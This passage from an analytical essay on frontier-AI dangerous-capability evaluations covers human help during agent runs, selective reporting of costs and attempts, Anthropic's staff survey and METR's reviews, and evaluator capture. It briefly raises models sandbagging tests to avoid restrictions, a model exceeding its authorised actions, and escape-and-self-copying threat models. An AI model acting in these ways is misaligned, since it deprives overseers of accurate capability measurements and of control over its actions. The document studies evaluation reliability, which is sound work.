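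During the runs, people fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable. In METR's terms, the bug was a spurious failure that any user would want to remove. The request for a rewrite is closer to real help, since writing clearly is part of research and the agents had not noticed the problem. The extension also favoured the agents, because the researchers granted it after seeing drafts that the agents had rated as weak rejects. Giving more time only to failing runs will raise the success rate, just as restarts do.

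Despite this help, the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The interventions could only have improved the papers, so they make the failure more convincing. A trial with two questions, graded by people who knew that an AI had written the papers, can't support a precise estimate. Still, another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

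Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a similarly strict test in mathematics, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so nobody can quietly repair a faulty argument. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every model works autonomously on the same problems, with one attempt per problem and the same limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

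Epoch AI also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various agent set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Remaining 63 problems | 0 of 172 | No solutions |

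The number of solved problems rose from two to five for more than one reason. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so those runs would have failed under the original budget. Repeated attempts also raised the count, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. With the same mixture of budgets and set-ups, a single attempt at each of the five problems would have solved roughly 3.2 of them, the sum of their success rates (½ + 1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓).

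Reporting only successes would distort the cost even more. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, nearly 140 times as much. A reader who saw only the smaller figure might conclude that almost anyone could afford to solve famous problems, but it leaves out the money spent on other attempts because no one knew in advance which problems the model could solve.

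Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its own and does not count them towards any model's score, because they did not follow the test's rules. Developers' announcements often omit the information needed for such a comparison. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical advances by Astra, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not disclose how many such failures there were, what they cost or how much guidance people had given, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

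### When a ban on help hides the danger

If evaluators respond by forbidding all human help, they can underestimate the risk instead. Suppose a model working alone completes a network intrusion in 2% of attempts, while a skilled hacker succeeds in 20% of attempts without the model and 60% with it. A test that allows no help would measure only the 2%, and a developer might conclude that the model poses little cyber risk even though it triples a skilled attacker's success rate.

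The error is most likely when people are good at exactly what the model lacks. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at engineering but poor at judging which ideas to pursue. A researcher could supply that judgment in a few minutes a day and leave the engineering to the agents, so the rejection of the agents' papers doesn't prove that such agents can't accelerate AI research. Finkelstein similarly finds that, in biology, AI agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

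How much human help a test allows should depend on the threat model. If the concern is a system that escapes human control and copies itself, the test should allow no help, since nobody will be there to give any. If the concern is a lone novice, the test should allow whatever help a novice can find alone. A state intelligence service has programmers and specialists, so a test of what a model adds for such a group should include people like them. This last test costs the most and is the hardest to staff, because the evaluator has to compete with governments and companies for the same experts.

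### Help for people in a trial

Participants in an uplift trial can also get unrecorded help. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave help deliberately in their ten-person laboratory trial. When participants got stuck, a specialist offered assistance, such as help writing another prompt, without leading them directly to the next step. Participants who failed could also try again after brief guidance. On first attempts, three people succeeded in the AI group and one in the control group. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. The researchers warn against treating the control group's success rate as the true rate for people without AI.

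Help of this kind tends to make uplift look smaller, because the group without AI has more failures to rescue. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it, the uplift ratio is 2.5. If an instructor rescues half of those who would otherwise fail in each group, the rates rise to 60% and 75%, and the ratio falls to 1.25. Help with prompts can make uplift look larger, because it benefits only the AI group. The trial then measures the combined value of the system and a good tutor.

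Friends have a similar effect in trials that last for weeks. A participant may describe a failed experiment to a flatmate who studies biology and come back the next day with the answer. Unlike secret use of AI by control participants, this might make the trial more realistic, since novices outside the trial have friends too. But someone trying to make a weapon may not dare to ask friends for help. Researchers can at least ask participants after each session whom they consulted and about what.

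Refusing all help brings back the floor effect, because people who get stuck early never reach the later steps. It is better to record where each participant first fails unaided, then help them past that point and score the later steps separately. The main result still comes from unaided work, and the later steps show where AI would matter to someone who had got further. Instructors should read hints from a fixed list, so that everyone stuck at the same point gets the same help.

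### Keeping an account of the help

The basic remedy is a log of every human intervention. Each entry should give the time, the exact message or change, the reason for it and whether it was specific to the task. Software can save most of this automatically, but it can't record the tasks an evaluator considered and dropped, so the log should also list every task and run the evaluator started, including pilots.

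A log doesn't show whether the help was necessary. Evaluators can test this by restoring the saved state from just before an intervention and letting the model continue several times without it. If the model gets past the obstacle in six of ten runs, the intervention mostly saved time. If it fails in all ten, the intervention was probably decisive. Testing every intervention this way on a week-long task would be expensive, but testing only the few that preceded a breakthrough provides most of the benefit.

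Evaluators can then sort results by level of autonomy. One possible scale is:

| What people do during the task | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| Give the goal and nothing else | The system can do the task alone |
| Approve decisions at points fixed in advance | The system can do the task if someone gives permission |
| Correct mistakes or suggest approaches | The system can do the task with a competent supervisor |
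| Plan each step and check the result | The system speeds up people who could already plan the task |

The most substantial human help in a run should determine the run's autonomy level, because averaging would hide one decisive hint among hours of independent work. Whoever judges which help was substantial should have no stake in the answer. Anthropic uses autonomy levels to rate its own automated research, with its own models as the raters.

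Fixing the tasks, budget and number of attempts in advance prevents evaluators from stopping when they like the result. They can still make further attempts if they report them separately, as Epoch AI did. A single budget can hide capabilities that matter for safety decisions. For example, a $300 budget would have hidden three of the five problems that GPT-6 Astra could solve. Reporting the success rate at several budgets avoids this and lets readers look up the result for the budget a particular attacker could afford.

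When experts work with a model, the comparison should include similar experts working without it. The AI-only arm that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding also makes it possible to calculate what they call a synergy ratio:

S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

If experts succeed 30% of the time alone and 60% with AI, the uplift ratio is 2, regardless of how well the system does alone. If the system alone succeeds 5% of the time, S is also 2, because the expert and the system together succeed twice as often as the better of the two alone. The gain then depends on having both. If the system alone succeeds 50% of the time, S is only 1.2, and someone with no expertise could get most of that performance. These two cases call for different safeguards, but a trial without an AI-only arm would not distinguish them.

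The human-only arm takes the most labour. Anthropic estimates that an analysis like its enzyme search can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so just five scientists working without AI could need more than a year of labour in total. Evaluators could reduce this by giving both groups two weeks to search a smaller database that contains an unpublished discovery.

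## Developers judging their own decisions

Even when all human help is logged, someone has to judge how much it mattered. In most dangerous-capability evaluations, that person works for the company that built the model. The company also sets the capability threshold, chooses the tests and decides what the results mean. If it concludes that the model is below the threshold, it can sell the model sooner and with fewer safeguards.

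The escape-room owner would have the same conflict if most of her bookings came from photographs that players post online. Suppose her rule had been to collect phones if beginners with the AI system escaped "about as often" as veterans, and half of the beginner teams escaped, compared with three in five veteran teams. She could honestly decide either way whether that result met her rule, but she would lose customers only if she decided that it did, because players without phones couldn't take photographs.

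A developer's interests can differ from the public's even when everyone agrees on the probability of harm. Suppose releasing a model is worth $1 billion to its developer and nothing to anyone else. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. Release pays off for the developer if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but for society only if it is below 1%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, a developer that follows its own interest will release a model that the public would want held back.

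### Judgment calls that add up

This conflict can affect a result even when everyone is honest. A developer decides how to word the threshold, which tests to run, which odd answers to investigate, which findings to publish and whether an old rule still applies. If each of these five choices could reasonably go either way, and each favourable choice lowers the apparent risk by 15%, five favourable choices lower it by 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). A reviewer who checked the choices one at a time might still accept them all.

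Developers can also make opposite decisions on similar evidence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, from April 2026, reports that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 seemed only slightly worse at carrying out a cyberattack than Mythos, which Anthropic had not released. Either company may have been right, since the danger also depends on safeguards and on who gets access. But the test results did not settle whether to release the models, so each company relied on its own judgment.

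### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much can depend on such judgments. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because that is the field it understands best. It reasoned that if the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it could not automate research in other fields either.

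METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the evidence Anthropic used. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so the results would have looked reassuring even if all 16 had put it at 40%.

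Five of the 16 survey participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages to clarify what they had meant. It wrote in the model's system card that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The Risk Report's summary of the survey stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

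| How to count the survey | Below 50% | Other answer, or no direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Answers after the follow-up | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asking people what they meant is sensible, because some will have misread the question. But if a developer asks only those who gave unwelcome answers, it corrects mistakes in one direction and leaves the others. Suppose 30 of 100 staff think a model could do the job and 70 think it couldn't, and one in ten of each group gives the wrong answer by mistake. Then 34 people answer that it could, 7 of them mistakenly. Checking only those 34 answers lowers the count to 27, because the developer never asks the three people who mistakenly answered that it couldn't. Checking everyone gives the correct count of 30. If the conversations also lead a third of the 27 to back down,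 the final count is 18.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It rated both the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, but the small sample makes the first answers hard to interpret. If the 16 were a random sample of similar staff, five answers above the lowest one would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of such staff answering that way.

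The form also made the stakes clear. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is the level of safeguards above ASL-3, which Anthropic already applied. A statement at the top described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4. That wording is neutral, but the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff could tell which answer the company expected. METR thought this might have nudged them towards understating what the model could do.

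METR considered the width of the lowest category a more serious problem. It also doubted that staff could make accurate estimates, because developers in its own productivity trial had badly misjudged how AI affected their work. Staff who had spent little time with the model would find it especially hard to guess what it could do with better tools.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic gave no reason to believe that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in, say, biology. And a model can greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers. If choosing research directions is 10% of the work and AI does everything else almost instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast while people still choose the directions.

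### A correct conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to show this. METR based its agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model automating an important field. If METR had seen only Anthropic's published evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

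When Anthropic decided to release the model in February, it did not yet have those months of experience. METR began its official review on 6 March and shared its final versions on 27 April. The good outcome does little to show that the method works, because always rating models "below the threshold" would also give the right result for every model until the first dangerous one.

Anthropic privately gave METR better evidence than it published: an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this evidence made the risk look meaningfully lower, though it was not enough on its own. Selective reporting can therefore make a developer's argument look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

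Anthropic could also redact sensitive information from the review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication. It made no redactions and METR published the review. A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, and readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. Anthropic reduced the second problem by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

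METR published two versions of its review of the Risk Report. The original, which METR recommends that readers use, assesses the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct two problems. The report didn't state that one participant never directly answered, which METR had rated a significant issue, and it didn't describe the assumed improvements to scaffolding as "modest", which METR had rated minor. In the updated version, METR drops its objections to how Anthropic presented the evidence but keeps its objections to the reasoning. An appendix lists the two dropped objections, so readers of either version can learn that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a reassuring one. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its March review of a separate Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

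### Was AI making research twice as fast?

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was significantly speeding up its own research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it did so with less conviction because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

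In September, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate of the speedup was at least 1.5 times. On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

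METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. These unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, which Mowshowitz points out is how someone could read the released models alone.

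The September conclusion and METR's estimate do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic was judging how much AI had accelerated progress, whereas METR's 1.9 covers acceleration from every cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times, which is well inside METR's interval. METR also had data up to late October, and a recent speedup may not yet count as "sustained". An estimate of at least 1.5 is compatible with 2 in any case.

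METR compared Anthropic's public August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story carried by NDTV). Cotra read her METR colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's scaling policy and thought that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether it had depends on how long an acceleration must last, whether causes other than AI count, and whether progress on well-specified tasks is enough. As long as those points are open, the company can settle them after seeing the data.

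METR's estimate could also be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, which would make the acceleration look larger. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 times. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have increased further in recent months. The METR staff who worked on the assessment disagreed with each other, though they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

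Staff surveys have also suggested danger. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put in little effort, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. If half of the time needed for progress is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, making the other half 12 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12)). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had criticised an earlier staff survey and asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it.

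METR (2026) considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. A developer should therefore hold surveys to the same standard whatever their results. It shouldn't dismiss a quick poll that suggests rapid progress and then rely on 16 tick-box answers to rule that progress out.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It cut a detailed description of the data and the analysis of bottlenecks, which are shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that might slow progress. The public therefore knows that METR saw no strong bottleneck for the next 12 months, but not why. METR has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times as it received more information.

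The agreement allowed METR to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that the findings depended on redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, shows that METR also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

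Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk.

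The second reason is serious, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone else who wants to speed it up. But both reasons support removing the same passages, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular cut. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR still published a higher estimate than Anthropic's own, which is some evidence that the company did not use the redactions to control the conclusion.

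McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its scaling policy. To compare that analysis with METR's, readers will need to know whether it includes unreleased models, how it separates the effects of AI from those of other causes, and how it defines "sustained".

### Changing the rules

A developer can also stay within its rules by rewriting them. Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* examined whether the company had kept that promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The policy then in force gave general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. Anthropic called the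 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. The company's main list of policy versions did not mention the dropped promise, though a linked document showing the edits discussed it.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as a plan of action that the company can change at any time, not a set of commitments. The main elements of the new version are a safety roadmap, Risk Reports every three to six months, and approval by senior executives and the board for big advances in capability. Anthropic also separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

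Some changes to old rules are improvements. A threshold written in 2023 may refer to tests that every new model now passes, in which case it no longer indicates danger. Flexibility also lets developers respond to unforeseen risks. But outsiders can no longer check a decision against a fixed promise, so they have to trust the company's argument for each model. The first Risk Report under the new policy relied on the survey of 16 staff.

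### Models that rate their own work

Developers now also have models make some of these judgments. Anthropic, for example, has its own models rate the autonomy of its automated research. Researchers outside the companies also rely on models to check their work, on a smaller scale. Kwa, who estimated the speedup at Anthropic from the volume of code, notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

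A model can rate thousands of tasks that people would never have time to read. But when it rates its own work, it may overlook the mistakes it made. A model that underperforms on tests to avoid restrictions might also skew its ratings for the same reason. If a model also writes the tests, they may omit whatever it didn't think of. METR had models design evaluations and found none of them useful.

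Replacing the rater can create a false trend. Suppose AI leads 10% of research tasks and every rater recognises all of those. The old rater wrongly credits AI with leading 5% of the remaining tasks, and the new rater does so for 15%. The measured share rises from 14.5% to 23.5%, although the research hasn't changed. This error exaggerates what AI can do, while a stricter new rater would hide real progress.

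Developers can detect the problem by having each new rater score a fixed set of old tasks. They also need people to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. If people and the model agree on 90% of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Reading 200 long research records takes weeks of skilled labour, but much less than reading every record.

### Decisions that cost the developer

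Companies sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had become its first model to reach that level. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

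Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost at least some weeks of sales from a finished product because of its own tests. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised one of its risk estimates as a result.

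These decisions are good evidence that developers don't always find what they want to find, but weaker evidence about borderline cases. The Critical designation came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when OpenAI would have struggled to defend a claim that its models lacked serious hacking ability. A mildly biased company would still accept overwhelming evidence of danger, and its bias would show only where the evidence was mixed, as it was for Opus 4.6. A public finding that a model is dangerously capable can also attract customers, though that is a poor explanation for shelving a model.

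### Why developers still do the testing

Developers have advantages in judging their own models that outsiders cannot easily match. They can test a model during training, compare it with unreleased ones, remove its refusals and ask the people who built it why it fails. Even METR, which described its access for the November assessment as unprecedented, got its information through a narrow channel, and Anthropic turned down a small number of its data requests.

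This access can make a company's estimate more accurate than an independent one. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 times was closer to what METR eventually found.

Expertise is also scarce outside the companies. METR considers the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely the company's best-informed researchers on measuring AI acceleration. In its earlier review, METR did not investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacked the necessary knowledge of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

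External review also takes time. METR's review of the February Risk Report took 52 days from its official start to the final versions, and its work inside Anthropic lasted 78 days. Anthropic finished training two more models during or around those 78 days. If every decision had to wait for a review that long, reviewers would often be assessing a model the company had already replaced. Developers will therefore keep making the first judgment, and the practical problem is to make that judgment harder to distort and easier to check.

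### Making self-assessment harder to bend

A written decision rule removes much of the discretion, provided the company fixes it before anyone sees the results. For a staff survey, the rule could be:

1. Forty people who have used the model for at least two weeks each give a percentage for the chance that it can do the job.
2. The company cannot rule out the capability if the median answer is above 5%, or if more than four people answer above 20%.
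3. A missing or unclear answer counts as above 20%.

These limits are only examples, and any fixed limit will sometimes be wrong. The company could let managers freely add safeguards beyond what the rule requires, but make them publish their reasons for using fewer. Whenever it changes a threshold, it could report the current model's result under both the old and new rules, so that readers know whether the change altered the decision. The main drawback is more false alarms, because a rule that counts every unclear answer as a warning will delay some harmless models.

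Asking better questions would take little effort. METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff give any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how much access each person had to the model and for how long. If answers need clarifying, someone who doesn't know which result the company prefers should follow up with a random sample of participants as well as those who gave surprising answers. METR would also like Anthropic to report measures that might change earlier than staff opinion, such as how efficiently the company turns computing power into better models.

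A separate internal reviewer can question the evidence before a release, without the delays and confidentiality problems of bringing in outsiders. Anthropic produces an internal review of its Risk Reports, and it showed the February review to METR but did not publish it. The reviewer should write a conclusion before reading management's, report to the board, and have no bonus that depends on the release date. Even then, a reviewer who owns stock in the company will gain financially if it succeeds.

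Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be financially independent of the company and can request an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. If external reviews happened by default unless the Trust published a reason to skip one, they would not depend on someone deciding to challenge the company.

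Developers could also publish disagreement, as Kwa did in noting his colleagues' dissent and METR did in its November assessment. This makes the estimates more useful because readers can see that experts with similar information reached different answers. A developer could state how many of its reviewers rejected the official conclusion and publish their best argument, with names and secrets removed.

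When only a handful of people at a company work on a question, removing names may not hide who wrote an objection, so some dissenters will stay silent unless the company protects them. Dissenters can also be wrong, and a long list of minor objections would bury the important ones. For Opus 4.6, readers would have learned more from a paragraph on why five of 16 staff first gave a different answer than from the statement that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

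## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

Employees who dispute their company's conclusion may fear for their jobs. Outside evaluators depend on the company too, because they need its permission to test an unreleased model and often need its computing power, goodwill or money.

Suppose the escape-room owner asks a local puzzle club whether phones are spoiling her hardest room. She lets the club play for free, its members hope to be the first into her next room, and one of them has applied to work for her. Their verdict could favour her even if nobody lies, because the members might test only the puzzles she suggests, or describe a weakness more gently than they would for a stranger.

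Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's questions, methods or reports shift towards the interests of the party being evaluated. In safety testing, capture usually makes a model look less dangerous, but it can raise scores if the developer wants to advertise what its model can do.

Dependence on the developer can distort the overall picture even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half of evaluators are strict and report a problem with a borderline model 60% of the time, while the other half are lenient and report one 20% of the time. In the first round, 40% of reports are critical. If the developer stops inviting anyone who reports a problem, that share falls to 33% in the second round, 28% in the third and 24% in the fourth, although no evaluator has changed their standards.

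### Forms of dependence and their traces

| What the evaluator depends on | How it could bend the result | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Evaluators soften findings to keep a customer | Contracts and fees; milder reports from paid evaluators than from unpaid ones on the same model |
| Free access and computing credits | Evaluators avoid disputes that could end the supply | The value of the credits; projects that stop when the credits do |
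| The hope of being invited back | Evaluators hold back, or the developer drops its critics | Critical evaluators missing from later system cards |
| Job moves | Staff avoid offending a former or future employer | Employment dates, job talks and unsold shares |
| Shared funders | Several evaluators have the same blind spots, or spare a funder's investments | Grant records and the funders' stakes in AI companies |
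| Agreed scope and staff contacts | Evaluators answer a safe question and never reach the dangerous one | Gaps between what they proposed and what they did; refused requests |
| The developer's control over publication | Unfavourable findings or evidence disappear | Differences between private and public reports; long delays |

Most of these traces are only hints. An evaluator may be missing from the next system card because it was busy or did poor work the last time. Some traces exist only if someone records them, so readers cannot check which requests the developer refused if the evaluator never wrote them down.

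### Who does the testing

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and who funded that evaluator. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

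The count gives a quick question set the same weight as a months-long trial, so it is a poor measure of how much the outside work influenced decisions. It also includes only relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. Concentrated funding doesn't prove that funders influence findings, because funding would probably be concentrated anyway in a young field with few interested donors.

Agreement among several evaluators is still less reassuring when they share funding. If shared assumptions give the errors of any two evaluators a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for people doing several laboratory tasks.

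Developers also control the timetable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give the biosecurity group SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, then received only four days. According to a standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

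A short test usually understates what a model can do because evaluators have less time to elicit its capabilities. This can happen without anyone at the developer intending it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. That aim is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge what counts as meaningful.

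OpenAI also influences evaluators' methods. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says it gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own agent software. This probably improves the tests, since evaluators with weaker software could miss a dangerous capability. But if every evaluator starts from the developer's advice, they may all miss an approach that its staff never considered. Evaluators can reduce that risk by trying their own methods before they read the advice, though this duplicates some work.

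### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on evaluator capture comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed audit system and kept the rest under the existing one. Independent teams then repeated a sample of the measurements in both groups.

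Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but according to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement errors would not produce.

The regulator learned almost nothing from such audits. Out of every 100 plants, 59 broke the limit, but auditors reported violations at seven. Even if all seven reports were correct, 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports were breaking the limit, so a clean report lowered the probability of a violation only from 59% to about 56%.

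Under the reform, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might check their readings. In the second year, they also earned more for accurate readings. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limits. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked in both systems reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people.

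The Gujarat study shows that professionals will misreport widely when the firms they inspect choose and pay them, and that different incentives can correct this quickly. But it doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, so a regulator that copied only the central fund might get much less than the full benefit. Results were also easier to check in Gujarat than they are in AI evaluation, because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney. AI evaluators who get different results may have used different prompts, tools or versions of the model.

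The auditors were commercial firms competing for routine work, while many AI evaluators are non-profit groups with donors and a public reputation for rigour. These differences probably make outright false reporting rarer among AI evaluators. They offer less protection against a narrow question or a short deadline, because an evaluator can accept either without reporting a false number.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

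Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. It did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, later said that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI held some problems back to check.

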